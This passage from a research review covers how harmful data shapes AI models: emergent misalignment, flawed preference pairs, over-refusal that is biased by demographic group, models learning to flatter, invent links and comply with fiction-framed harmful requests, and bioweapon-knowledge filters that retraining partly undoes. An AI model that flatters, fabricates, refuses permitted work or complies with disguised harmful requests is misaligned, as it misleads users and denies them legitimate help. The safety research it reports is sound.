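Matching a page to a feature doesn't prove that such pages created it, so the researchers ran a partial test by fine-tuning the models on the pages themselves. They paired each page with a suitable user question and had a model remove web clutter while keeping the human author's content and tone. For comparison, they had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers using the same pages only as inspiration. They also repeated both procedures with random web pages. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 with 1,000 examples of each kind and the same learning rate, which sets how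 far each training step moves the weights.

| Fine-tuning data for Gemma 3 | Misaligned answers (%) | Incoherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages that match the feature | 4.6 | 32.1 |
| Random human-written pages | 1.7 | 37.1 |
| Machine-written pairs based on matching pages | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Machine-written pairs based on random pages | 4.0 | 8.8 |

The human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment in any of the three models tested this way. The highest rate was the 4.6% in the table, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Machine-written pairs on the same subjects caused clear misalignment while the model stayed mostly coherent. Pairs based on matching pages had a larger effect than pairs based on random pages, so the subject also mattered. Pairs based on pages for Gemma 3's feature also worked on Gemma 2, where up to 10.8% of answers were misaligned.

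These results do not establish that human-written stories are harmless. The scoring counts an answer as misaligned only if it is reasonably coherent. In one run, 83% of Llama's answers were incoherent after training on human pages, so at most 17% could have counted as misaligned. At the lowest learning rate, human pages and machine-written pairs had about the same small effect on Gemma 3 (2.5% and 2.1%). The gap appeared at higher learning rates, where web prose badly disrupted the models' ability to answer questions. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on 1,000 pages is also very different from pretraining on billions of them.

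Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. In a story, the model only describes the villain, whereas a harmful answer to a user's question puts the villain in the assistant's place. This would explain why the machine-written pairs work so well, but the experiment can't show whether the effect comes from the question-and-answer form or from something about machine-written phrasing. Settling that would require similar pairs written by people, and removing the villain stories before pretraining would test the stories' role directly. The researchers did neither, and lacked the computing budget for the second.

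### Which examples do the damage

If some examples contribute far more to misalignment than others, a developer might not need to clean all the training data. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether influence is uneven in this way in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence by calculating how giving it slightly more weight in training would change the model's tendency to give misaligned answers. They checked the estimates by removing examples and training again.

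Removing a random 20% of the data made almost no difference to misalignment. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. So some examples contributed more than others, but removing the most influential ones helped only a little. Training on 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on the full set.

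A classifier for harmful content did little to identify the influential examples. It distinguished bad advice from good almost perfectly, but when every example was bad, removing those it rated most harmful did not significantly change the result. The most influential examples were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but this explained only part of their influence. Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation for the rest.

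The ranking also varied from one model to another. For car advice, the influence scores of most models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from separate training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A list of the most damaging examples for one model is therefore only a rough guide to what would damage another. All these results come from fine-tuning data that is bad throughout, and they may not carry over to a web corpus in which a few per cent of pages are harmful.

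### Doubts about the persona account

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, and dispute that a villainous character explains it. They compared the model's internal activity on each test prompt with its activity on the fine-tuning data, using the original model before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts that were further from the data drew less malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. They found no such pattern when they instructed a model to play an evil character. A complete switch of persona should look more like the instructed case, with malicious answers to all kinds of prompts.

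They also changed the format of the bad examples while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. This suggests another possible explanation for the result of the experiment with web pages. A blog post about a villain looks very different from a user's question, so if format matters this much, the post should have little effect on how a model answers questions, whatever it contains.

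The two accounts are more compatible than Li and colleagues suggest. Fine-tuning could strengthen a persona that then appears mostly in contexts like those of the training examples. Their results count against the stronger claim that all misaligned models share one general direction of "evil", because removing the direction they found in a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

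Measurements of emergent misalignment are unreliable. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial traits of the data. Wang and colleagues had reported that 35 short training steps on secure code cut misalignment to 0.1%, and that the same number on unrelated health advice cut it to 0.5%. But this kind of rapid recovery largely disappeared in Rao and colleagues' experiments once they controlled for the length of the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall scores can misbehave in very different ways. They warn that the usual scores depend on a handful of questions, the choice of judge and arbitrary thresholds. A figure such as 62% is therefore best used for comparisons within one experiment,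 not to predict how often a deployed model would misbehave.

### The norms in the same text

The derivation at the start of this section applies to decency as much as to vice. People apologise, keep promises, comfort one another and object to cruelty in writing, and a model lowers its loss by learning to predict all of it. The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* is optimistic for this reason. It argues that human language is full of judgements about what is fair, honest or harmful, and that a model can't learn to predict the language without absorbing them. On this view, post-training works because it selects from norms the model has already learned. The essay concedes that models "inherit all of us", including the bad.

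Some of the research on emergent misalignment supports part of this view. A model can generalise from bad medical advice to bank robbery only if it has learned that what they have in common is being wrong. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to require fairly good knowledge of human morality. That knowledge may also remain after fine-tuning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that models can still represent a request as harmful internally after fine-tuning has made them comply with it.

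But a model can learn a norm without following it. The essay raises this objection itself, with the example of an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well, and replies that norms shape what a model does when nobody is steering it elsewhere. This is plausible for ordinary prompts, although GPT-2 and its contemporaries produced toxic text after many innocent ones. The essay also proposes a test of its view, which would fail if the framing of a prompt did not affect how readily base models behave like humans. A model trained only on extremist forums could also pass this test, because it checks whether pretraining teaches human patterns, not whether it favours the good ones.

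The argument is stronger as a point about the mix of the data. In the worked example, removing 1,580 hostile documents lowered the chance of a hostile continuation from 67% to 30%. A developer could reach the same 30% by keeping every hostile document and adding 1,843 others in which someone quotes the sneering remark and then answers it decently. *Alignment Pretraining* (discussed in a later section) applies a related idea to stories about AI. The two methods produce different models, even though the percentage is the same. The model trained on the extra documents was still trained on all 2,000 hostile ones, and a prompt unlike anything in the added material could still lead it to produce hostile text.

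## Harmful content in the data people make for alignment

Developers need examples of harmful requests to teach a model to refuse them during post-training. Post-training data therefore contains harmful text too, much of it included on purpose.

A well-known example is the Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), which Anthropic released in 2022. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) describes how crowdworkers made it. In one part, they asked a language model for advice or help, and in the other they tried to make it produce something harmful, which developers call red teaming. They then compared two answers and marked the more helpful one or, in the red-teaming part, the more harmful one. The rejected answer stays in the dataset because training needs an example of what to avoid. Anthropic deliberately gave the workers no definition of harm, so the prompts vary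 widely. Some concern bestiality and violent crime, and in one, a worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

Real users' conversations with chatbots can include harmful requests that no developer commissioned. For *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, took 120 harmful requests of a particular form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chats.

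The people who judge the answers also make mistakes and disagree, so they can mark a harmful answer as the better one. Preference training can reward a harmful answer even when the judgement is correct.

### What a preference pair teaches

Preference training commonly relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out how developers apply it to language models. Each answer has a score r for its quality, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b depends on the gap between the two scores:

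P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Nobody knows the scores in advance, so a separate reward model learns them by minimising −log P over the annotators' choices.

Suppose a user asks how to read a neighbour's email. Answer a suggests guessing the password, answer b explains a working attack in full, and the annotator marks a as less harmful. If both scores start at 0, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Training raises r(a) and lowers r(b), and when they reach 1 and −1, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. Scores of 101 and 99 would give the same loss, as would −99 and −101, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores. No fixed score separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, so the reward model can learn from this pair that a is better than b but can't learn that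 a is also bad.

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard ideal solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the penalty for moving. The table applies this formula, with β = 1, to a model that initially refuses the email request nine times in ten.

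| Answer | Before training (%) | After, if refusal scores 0 (%) | After, if refusal scores 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 80.0 | 96.7 |
| Guess the password (r = 1) | 8 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Working attack (r = −1) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

In the middle column, no annotator has compared the refusal with anything, so its score is still 0. Training makes the worst answer much rarer, as intended, but harmful answers overall double from 10% to 20%. In the last column, an annotator has preferred the refusal to answer a in another pair, so its score is 2, and harmful answers fall to about 3%. A real reward model would estimate the refusal's score from similar prompts, so the zero is only an illustration. Still, the example suggests that pairs of two harmful answers are much less risky when annotators have preferred a good answer in many other pairs.

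Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs. The DPO loss also depends only on a difference, between how much training has changed the probability of the chosen answer and how much it has changed that of the rejected one. If the chosen answer becomes half as probable and the rejected answer a tenth as probable, the loss improves even though both answers are now less likely. Training on a pair of harmful answers with DPO can therefore make a model more harmful, but it doesn't have to.

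Training directly on the chosen answer is riskier. Supervised fine-tuning treats answer a as an example to copy, and its loss, −log p(a), falls only if a becomes more probable. If the data has no other example for that prompt, a model with the lowest possible loss would suggest guessing the password every time. The annotator only said that a was better than b, and this training discards the comparison.

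Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen answers before they apply preference training to the pairs. Yeh and Li (2025) do this in *Clean First, Align Later* and describe it as the standard pipeline. Chehbouni and colleagues followed the same order.

### A check of 92,840 pairs

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, checked how many answer pairs in two popular datasets contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. They took 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF and 43,452 from Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment.

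In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe, and in HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 pairs, or 11.8% of the total.

| Combination | PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | HH-RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Both unsafe | 81.9 | 4.8 |
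| Both safe | 1.8 | 85.4 |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Kumar and colleagues write that the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are "effectively inverted", but by their own numbers this is true of about 0.3% of the pairs. In most of the rest, both answers are unsafe, and the label may well be correct because it records only which answer is safer. The dataset has a separate label for the more helpful answer. A developer who takes "chosen" to mean "good" and uses the chosen answers as training examples would be training the model mostly on unsafe text.

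The HH-RLHF figure is less worrying than it looks. Kumar and colleagues explain it by saying that "rejected" means less helpful in this dataset, but that applies only to the part where workers asked for help. Their sample must include many pairs from that part, since it is larger than the entire red-teaming part of about 42,000 conversations. If someone asks how to use oregano, both answers are probably safe, and the better cooking advice should be preferred. Such a pair is useless for teaching refusal but does no damage. A damaging pair is one like the request for a senator's home address, where the worker preferred "Sure, what's your question?" to a plain refusal.

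These numbers depend on the judge's accuracy. To test it, two of the researchers labelled 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels, and their labels matched the judge's on 93%. Nearly all of the judge's errors were unsafe answers that it had labelled safe. The researchers considered 13 of the 100 answers it had labelled safe to be unsafe, and only one of the 100 it had labelled unsafe to be safe.

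If the same error rates applied to the two datasets, about 84% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF would be unsafe, and about 76% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF would be safe. The main findings would still hold, but roughly 1,400 of the 10,931 chosen answers in the cleaned set would be harmful. These estimates are rough because the 200 answers came from newer models responding to standard safety tests, not from either dataset.

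### A hand audit of HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues had already examined the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF more closely. They read 4,200 conversations and sorted the answers that workers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused on safety grounds or explained why the request was harmful. (Kumar and colleagues also kept 11.8% of their pairs, but this is a coincidence.) Another 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were harmless because the model had produced nonsense, repeated the request or asked what the user meant instead of answering.

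Kumar and colleagues' judge rated only 6.6% of the chosen answers in HH-RLHF unsafe. The two samples differ in more than one way, but most of the gap probably comes from the pairs about cooking and similar subjects. A safety judge would also rate nonsense as safe, so a dataset that passes may still train a model to give confused answers.

Something like this happened when Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on the dataset. None had previous safety training. The largest was Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters, and another was a version of GPT-2. After training on the helpful part alone, GPT-2 refused fewer than 0.1% of unsafe test prompts. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61%, but it also refused 34% of safe prompts, up from 0.1%, and the word "sorry" appeared in a fifth of its outputs. Some of these outputs were apologies for not understanding the question.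 The test counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the 61% includes some of these apologies as well as actual refusals.

Refusal rates also differed across demographic groups. Chehbouni and colleagues took harmless prompts about discrimination and changed only the group mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

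The likely cause is how people made the data. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-teaming part, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful part. A model can learn from this that any mention of a minority signals danger. To test this, the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and trained again. GPT-2 then refused less often for almost all the terms, but its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%. Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts after the change.

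These models are tiny by today's standards, and current assistants would not refuse 92% of such prompts. The audit is more useful as an example of a harm that a toxicity filter would miss. Hostile prompts belonged in this data, and the problem was too few ordinary questions about the same people in the helpful part.

### When annotators disagree with the rules

Better instructions might reduce these problems, but it is unclear by how much. Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles that a developer might adopt, such as avoiding racism and being helpful, and used GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair better followed each principle. In 15 to 20% of pairs the principles conflicted, so someone had to decide which principle took priority. In other pairs, no principle favoured either answer.

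When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, human annotators still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. These figures can't be read as error rates, because the annotators had never seen the principles and GPT-4o can misjudge an answer. GPT-4o went against the consensus in under 1% of cases, which shows only that its judgments are consistent with each other.

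Using expert annotators does not remove the difficulty either. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of medical answers and rated both on several safety criteria. The preferred answer scored no higher than the rejected one in 39 to 46% of votes, depending on the criterion, and in 19.8% of votes it scored no higher on any criterion. Many of these could be ties between two safe answers, so they don't mean that clinicians often preferred dangerous advice. But a reward model is trained only on which answer won, not on whether the clinician chose it for safety, clarity or tone.

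### What cleaning gains

Yeh and Li compared 13 automatic ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each cleaned version and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

The most reliable method checked each pair's label against six publicly available reward models and removed the pair if most of them disagreed with the label. The average score rose from 6.0 to 7.3 on HH-RLHF and from 6.3 to 8.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but much less on the other two datasets. Using GPT-4o as a single judge raised the score on three datasets but lowered it from 6.5 to 5.7 on the fourth.

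Flipping the suspect labels usually worked less well than removing the pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping the labels the committee disputed cut the score to 3.2, about half the score with the uncleaned data. Kumar and colleagues' numbers help to explain this, because when both answers are harmful, flipping the label only changes which harmful answer the training rewards. Yeh and Li also found that many disputed pairs in another dataset had vague or incomplete prompts, so neither ranking of the answers would have been much use.

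The scores are a reward model's ratings of the answers, which also reflect helpfulness and style. They don't measure how often the trained models agreed to harmful requests. There is also no set of correct labels to compare the methods against, so Yeh and Li can't say how many good pairs each method discarded.

In Goodfire's experiment on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, which measured harmful answers directly, swapping labels worked better than removal. The seven-billion-parameter version refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO it complied with many of them if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

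To find the cause, they recorded the difference in the model's internal activity between complying and refusing. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected answers matched it. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping their labels instead cut harmful answers by 78%, but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. In many of these pairs, the chosen answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused it, so swapping the labels made the refusal the chosen answer. Most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF have no refusal that could be promoted this way.

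The labels in these examples were also inconsistent. The chosen answer in one pair was a poem mocking a public figure's looks, while in another it was a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. Models wrote all these answers (a later section covers machine-written data), but developers also have to decide which answers to reward when people write them.

Kumar and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed, which gave harmful answers to about 92% of prompts on three safety tests. Ordinary DPO on about 7,400 cleaned pairs reduced this to 22%. With 36,000 pairs from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, the figure was 72%. Kumar and colleagues think the BeaverTails pairs are noisier, but the two sets also differ in other ways. The researchers never trained a model on the uncleaned pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, so it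 is unclear how much of the improvement came from cleaning.

### How few bad examples it takes

Alignment data is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so each bad example matters more. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier showed that a few harmful examples can weaken a model's safety training, even if they don't look alarming.

Bhalla and colleagues tested how easily a small part of the data can teach a model an unintended trait. They altered the examples for 5% of the prompts, in both the fine-tuning data and the preference pairs, to favour traits such as overconfidence, avoiding conflict or bringing up goblins. The model picked up every trait they tried. In the goblin test, about half of its answers mentioned goblins, often in unrelated contexts. Most of these traits are harmless in themselves, but the same procedure could be used with harmful ones.

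This sensitivity limits what partial cleaning can achieve. In the experiments with bad career advice, 5% of the examples did roughly as much damage as the full set, so a filter that removes nine in ten harmful examples may leave enough to do similar damage. But in ordinary alignment data, good responses to the same kind of request would probably dilute the effect, as the refusal does in the email example.

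### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Because toxicity checks and human spot checks don't reliably find the damaging examples, some researchers try to predict a dataset's effect before training on it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) summarises a method by Bhalla and colleagues. They run each pair through the model and use a sparse autoencoder to find which internal features differ between the chosen and rejected answers. They then predict that DPO will strengthen the features that are more common in chosen answers. Across behaviours, these predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned.

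Goodfire tried the method on Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs for the Olmo models. DPO on this data improved the models' general performance but made them substantially more likely to answer harmful requests. Many of the pairs that caused this presented the request as fiction. In one, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in an invented world and find a drug dealer, and the chosen answer plays along while the rejected one refuses. After training on such pairs, a model helped a user who claimed to be writing a thriller with illegal modifications to a gun, which it had refused to do before. Goodfire reports that training on the corrected data kept the performance gain without the loss of safety. Its experiments used Llama models, however, and the finished Olmo 3 went through reinforcement learning that raised its safety scores.

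Goodfire could only partly correct two other problems. The chosen answers on sensitive topics often contained web links, so the models learned to produce more links, almost all of them invented. The models also learned to flatter people who sent in nonsensical theories of physics. Another cluster of pairs rewarded detailed stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, which developers would be unlikely to test for. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product, so independent results would be useful.

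In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict failures without looking inside the model. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested each for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. This produced more than 5,000 forecasting questions about whether a given dataset would make a given failure clearly more common in a given model. Some datasets caused emergent misalignment with only 1,000 examples of one kind of bad behaviour in one field.

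Leading models were poor at these forecasts when simply asked. On a test set where half the failures occurred, Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%, about the same as guessing. The researchers' own system was right 69.7% of the time. In this system, one model reads a sample of the dataset and describes any corrupting patterns, and another rates how strongly and how broadly those patterns push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines the ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the target model already shows it.

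That is useful as a warning but is a weak basis for deciding which data to keep. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a common fine-tuning dataset, all of which had passed a moderation filter. On multiple-choice tests, the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models, with one tie. Compared with deleting the same number of conversations at random, though, the results were mixed. In longer conversations with GPT-4.1, the measure of misaligned behaviour rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all of it, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that the forecasts may help so little because they apply to whole datasets, whereas filtering requires judging each conversation separately.

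## Filtering out dangerous technical knowledge

Filtering may work better on dangerous technical knowledge than on toxic text because, as O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise, such knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as more effective on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least monitor requests and block dangerous ones.

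### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and the University of Oxford, built their filter around biology. They started with papers that the makers of an existing safety benchmark had sorted into general biology and subjects with some bearing on biological weapons. A language model extracted technical terms from the weapons-related papers, then checked whether each term was relevant on its own. The team dropped any term that had less than 40% of its occurrences in the weapons-related papers, which left 6,178 terms. Most are specialised, but a published sample also includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

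A simple program then searched all 410 million pretraining documents for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, 91.58% of the total, stayed in the dataset without further checks.

The remaining 8.42% could go to a classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model ModernBERT. It splits a long document into chunks, estimates the probability that each chunk contains the unwanted knowledge, and flags the whole document if any chunk exceeds a threshold. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, so an estimate just over 1% was enough to reject a document.

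Rejecting so many documents could have left the models with too little general scientific text. To avoid this, when the team used the classifier, they replaced the rejected documents with ones that had triggered the keyword list but passed the classifier. They also repeated a little of the filtered models' data so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each and compared two main filters. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter treats pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

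The keyword list caught 98% of the relevant test documents, but its precision was 58% on papers from the benchmark and 44% once the test included ordinary web pages. Precision on the real corpus was probably much lower, because relevant documents are far rarer there. When the team raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. If that is close to the true share of harmful documents, about eight in nine of the 34.5 million documents that the strong filter removed were harmless.

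Filtering took little compute compared with training. Using both stages throughout added 0.83% to the training compute, and the weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% came from generating extra documents to train the classifier.

### What the filtered models had not learned

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological threats. The questions are harmless but require knowledge close to the dangerous kind. But a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also used a second format, in which they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it gave to each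 answer.

| Test (% correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Threat-related biology, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

When the researchers scored the answers separately, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They kept some advantage on multiple choice, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible options. General ability barely changed, which is surprising given how much harmless text the keyword list removed.

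A filtered model might also have done badly because it had seen fewer examples of the question format. To check this, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two percentage points on the threat-related questions, so the gap remained.

However, all these models were weak. The team planned to stop training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full benchmark, and it reached 53%. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size, scored 67%. Filtering can't make much difference to a model that would have learned little about the subject anyway, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would reduce a leading model's knowledge.

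### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on text about the missing subjects. This training ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, longer than any comparable earlier test they knew of. The filtered models resisted it better than models with other safeguards in nearly every test.

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a dangerous subject. A circuit-broken model still contains much of the dangerous knowledge, and further training quickly brought it back, even when the training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that filtering had prevented the models from learning the material, while circuit breaking had mostly hidden what the model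 knew.

The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of training. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They expect suitable data to be harder to obtain, and point out that the benchmark and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make. But they also say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

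Filtering did not help when the missing information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they had learned enough general biology and reading comprehension to use facts they had never memorised. Circuit breaking interfered with this ability, and a model with both safeguards was harder to misuse than a model with either alone. But no combination of safeguards withstood further training together with an abstract in the prompt.

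This limit is more serious now that models routinely search the web. A person could find the same page with a search engine, as O'Brien and colleagues note, so the model may add little. But that argument weakens as models get better at combining and explaining what they find.

The team also tried adding false information to the midtraining data. They had Claude rewrite the relevant papers with the technical facts changed, hoping that a model that had learned false facts would be harder to retrain than one that had never learned the real ones. This didn't work, and the false papers raised scores on several tests, possibly because they made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

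Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, has since become more critical of it. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" and should have stressed that filtering is insufficient for open-weight models.

### Anthropic's 33%

Also in August 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on an equal number of examples that had passed a filter.

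Filtering lowered accuracy on dangerous-knowledge questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The headline figure is a 33% reduction, because the researchers counted only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting chance makes sense because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so k is (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. By this formula, the unfiltered model could answer about 116 of every 1,000 questions without guessing and the filtered model about 77, so filtering removed a third of a very small amount of knowledge.

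Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41% if the two scores err in opposite directions. The same formula applied to the Deep Ignorance multiple-choice results gives a reduction of 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one. When the answers are scored separately, the strong filter removes the whole advantage over guessing and the weak one removes about 84% of it. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different models, questions and subjects.

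The Anthropic filter did no clear damage to general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results in mathematics were too noisy to interpret. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

### The best classifier was not the best filter

The Anthropic team had first compared several ways to recognise dangerous documents, including a list of names, a simple word-based classifier and a small fine-tuned language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what counted as harmful, scored best. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model.

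Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned model for the main scan and tried adding Claude as a second step. The second step made the filter worse, and the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

The likely reason, suggested by Chen and colleagues, is that the test documents were very different from web pages. The team had no labelled pages, so they used Claude's answers to ordinary science questions as the harmless documents and its answers to weapons-related questions as the harmful ones. Both kinds were tidy and stayed on one subject, and another version of Claude could easily tell them apart. A real corpus contains old patents, badly scanned textbooks and long reports in which only one paragraph matters. Chen and colleagues add that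 a written description of harm may miss distinctions that a model can learn from labelled examples.

The two-step design may also have contributed. If Claude reviewed only the documents the smaller model had flagged, it could return documents to the training data but couldn't catch anything the smaller model had missed. Every dangerous page Claude wrongly cleared would then undo some of the filtering. In any case, the difference between 0.96 and 0.94 on synthetic documents was a poor predictor of what would happen in training.

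OpenAI also said it had filtered dangerous knowledge, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But companies publish few details, and Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that they are "incredibly secretive". O'Brien finds it hard to reconcile negative results from OpenAI with the positive ones from his own team and Anthropic.

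### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deleting a document also deletes everything harmless in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove only the words that convey the unwanted knowledge. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted their models to stay good at biology, a closely related subject. One page in their data is about growing vegetables in water and mentions foodborne illness only in passing. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole page, but a token filter can remove the mention of illness and keep the rest.

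A classifier first labels every token as medical or not. In the simpler version of the method, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. The usual pretraining loss becomes

−Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. A medical token adds nothing to the loss, so training never rewards the model for predicting it. The model can still learn something indirectly, because it uses the medical words as context for the words that follow. The stricter version, removal, prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a placeholder.

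Labelling individual tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features of an existing model that respond to medical text. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated the features more weakly, so that all of "insert the catheter" can be labelled and not just "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the full corpus.

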